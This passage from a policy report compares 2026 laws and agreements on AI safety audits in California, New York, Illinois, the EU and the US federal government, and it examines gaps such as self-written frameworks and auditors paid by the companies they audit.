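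### What the laws require

Most existing laws require companies to publish information and report accidents. Few require an outsider to check it.

| Measure | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents | the state's Attorney General, on the basis of reports and complaints | $1 million per violation | the framework duty covers only developers with revenue above $500 million; companies may redact trade secrets and security details |
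| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | the state must set criteria for approving expert auditors | a state agency | loss of approved status | developers don't have to hire an auditor |
| California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026 | AI auditors must register, stay independent and keep records | the same agency | removal from the register and referral for enforcement | covers only audits of what a company needs to comply with state law |
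| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | smaller developers |
| EU Code of Practice, under the AI Act | assess and reduce the most serious risks; usually use outside evaluators | the European Commission's AI Office | fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | two exemptions from outside evaluation |
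| White House accord, signed in September 2026 | internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | the auditor and the company's board | none | voluntary throughout |

#### California's duty to keep one's own promises

CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that SB 53 also protects employees who report serious risks. The protection matters because the Attorney General can't easily find a breach inside a company. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that invented a test result could therefore break the law even if its framework never required the test.

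The main weakness of SB 53 is that the company writes its own framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives legal force to whatever promises the company decides to keep in its framework. The company can put more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, as Anthropic does.

The penalty is small too. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the framework duty, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. A public finding that a company had misled people would probably damage it more than the fine.

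California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, including over OpenAI's disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

#### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who perform audits but don't require anyone to commission one. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the state couldn't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework". But under SB 813, developers don't need an audit to build or operate an AI system in California (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

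Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes the two tiers. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 requires every auditor who does the covered work to be on a state register. Auditors can't review their own earlier work or assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years, and each report must state the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

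Under SB 813, registered auditors can apply to become independent verification organisations, a higher status. Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the tests and methods they will use. The state will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then publish criteria for choosing the organisations. The state won't necessarily tell the organisations how safe a model has to be.

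SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor at "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In the Gujarat trial, the old system produced false readings on a large scale, even though it also had qualified auditors, limits on long relationships and the threat of losing certification. California's auditors may well behave better, since they will have more to lose and may face closer scrutiny. But the law leaves the central conflict in place, because the company can still choose and pay its auditor. The state agency could reduce the conflict when it writes its criteria, for example by requiring another team to repeat part of each audit.

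The definition of a covered audit also leaves a gap, because it includes only audits of controls that a company needs "for compliance with state law". If Anthropic hired someone to check its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the auditor might not need to register or follow the independence rules.

Companies do get one incentive to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may count this in the company's favour, but acknowledges that the meaning is unclear. The audit could also hurt the company if the auditor had found a problem that nobody fixed. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits, but this clause offers much narrower protection.

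On 18 September Newsom ordered the state agency to move faster. It must now publish the criteria for approved auditors by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The December date fits better with Mondaq's statement that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

Newsom also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to make recommendations on stronger measures, including placing approved auditors inside AI companies, having those auditors verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. The recommendations won't bind the companies, but California is considering checks much closer to what Brundage and colleagues propose.

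#### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act relies mainly on companies' own frameworks and reports. Its new office may give the state more expertise to judge them. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028.

That change matters because a company that expects an unfavourable result can't avoid a compulsory audit. The start date also gives auditors time to hire and train people. Illinois will still have to deal with the problems described above. If developers choose lenient auditors, and the auditors check only compliance with vague rules the developers wrote themselves, compulsory audits could produce many reports that reassure people without good reason. Brundage and colleagues warn that demanding more audits than competent people can perform encourages auditors to cut corners.

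#### Europe's exemptions from outside evaluation

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, many leading developers had signed it by January 2026, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

Signatories must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models, with two exemptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't find a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

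The exemption for similar models means that nobody has to repeat work for small updates. But the developer makes the initial comparison, as Google did with Deep Think, so it may use its own tests to justify going without external ones.

A company that says it could not find an evaluator is believable while so few exist. The excuse would become less believable if the company used it year after year, or offered terms that no serious evaluator could accept, so the AI Office should ask to see the offers that evaluators turned down. The Office gained the power to seek fines for general-purpose models in August 2026, and it does not appear to have announced a fine against a frontier developer since.

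#### The White House accord and federal bills

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised to maintain internal controls, set up a board committee and hire an outside auditor. SB 53 does not require an outside audit.

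However, nobody can enforce the accord in court, although a company that falsely claimed to have had an audit might break ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors. A company could hire an auditor for two weeks, give it access to one model and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The accord will be more useful if the companies publish their auditors' names, terms and assurance levels, because outsiders could then compare the audits.

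In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying an advanced model. Developers who broke this rule would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill would also give the government access to information that a company might refuse to show a private auditor, but the department would need far more specialists than most public bodies have.

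OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do, and it supported both of California's auditing bills, according to Xinhua. National rules could spare companies from satisfying several states' requirements, but they could also weaken oversight if Congress replaced the state laws with something less demanding. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

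The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.
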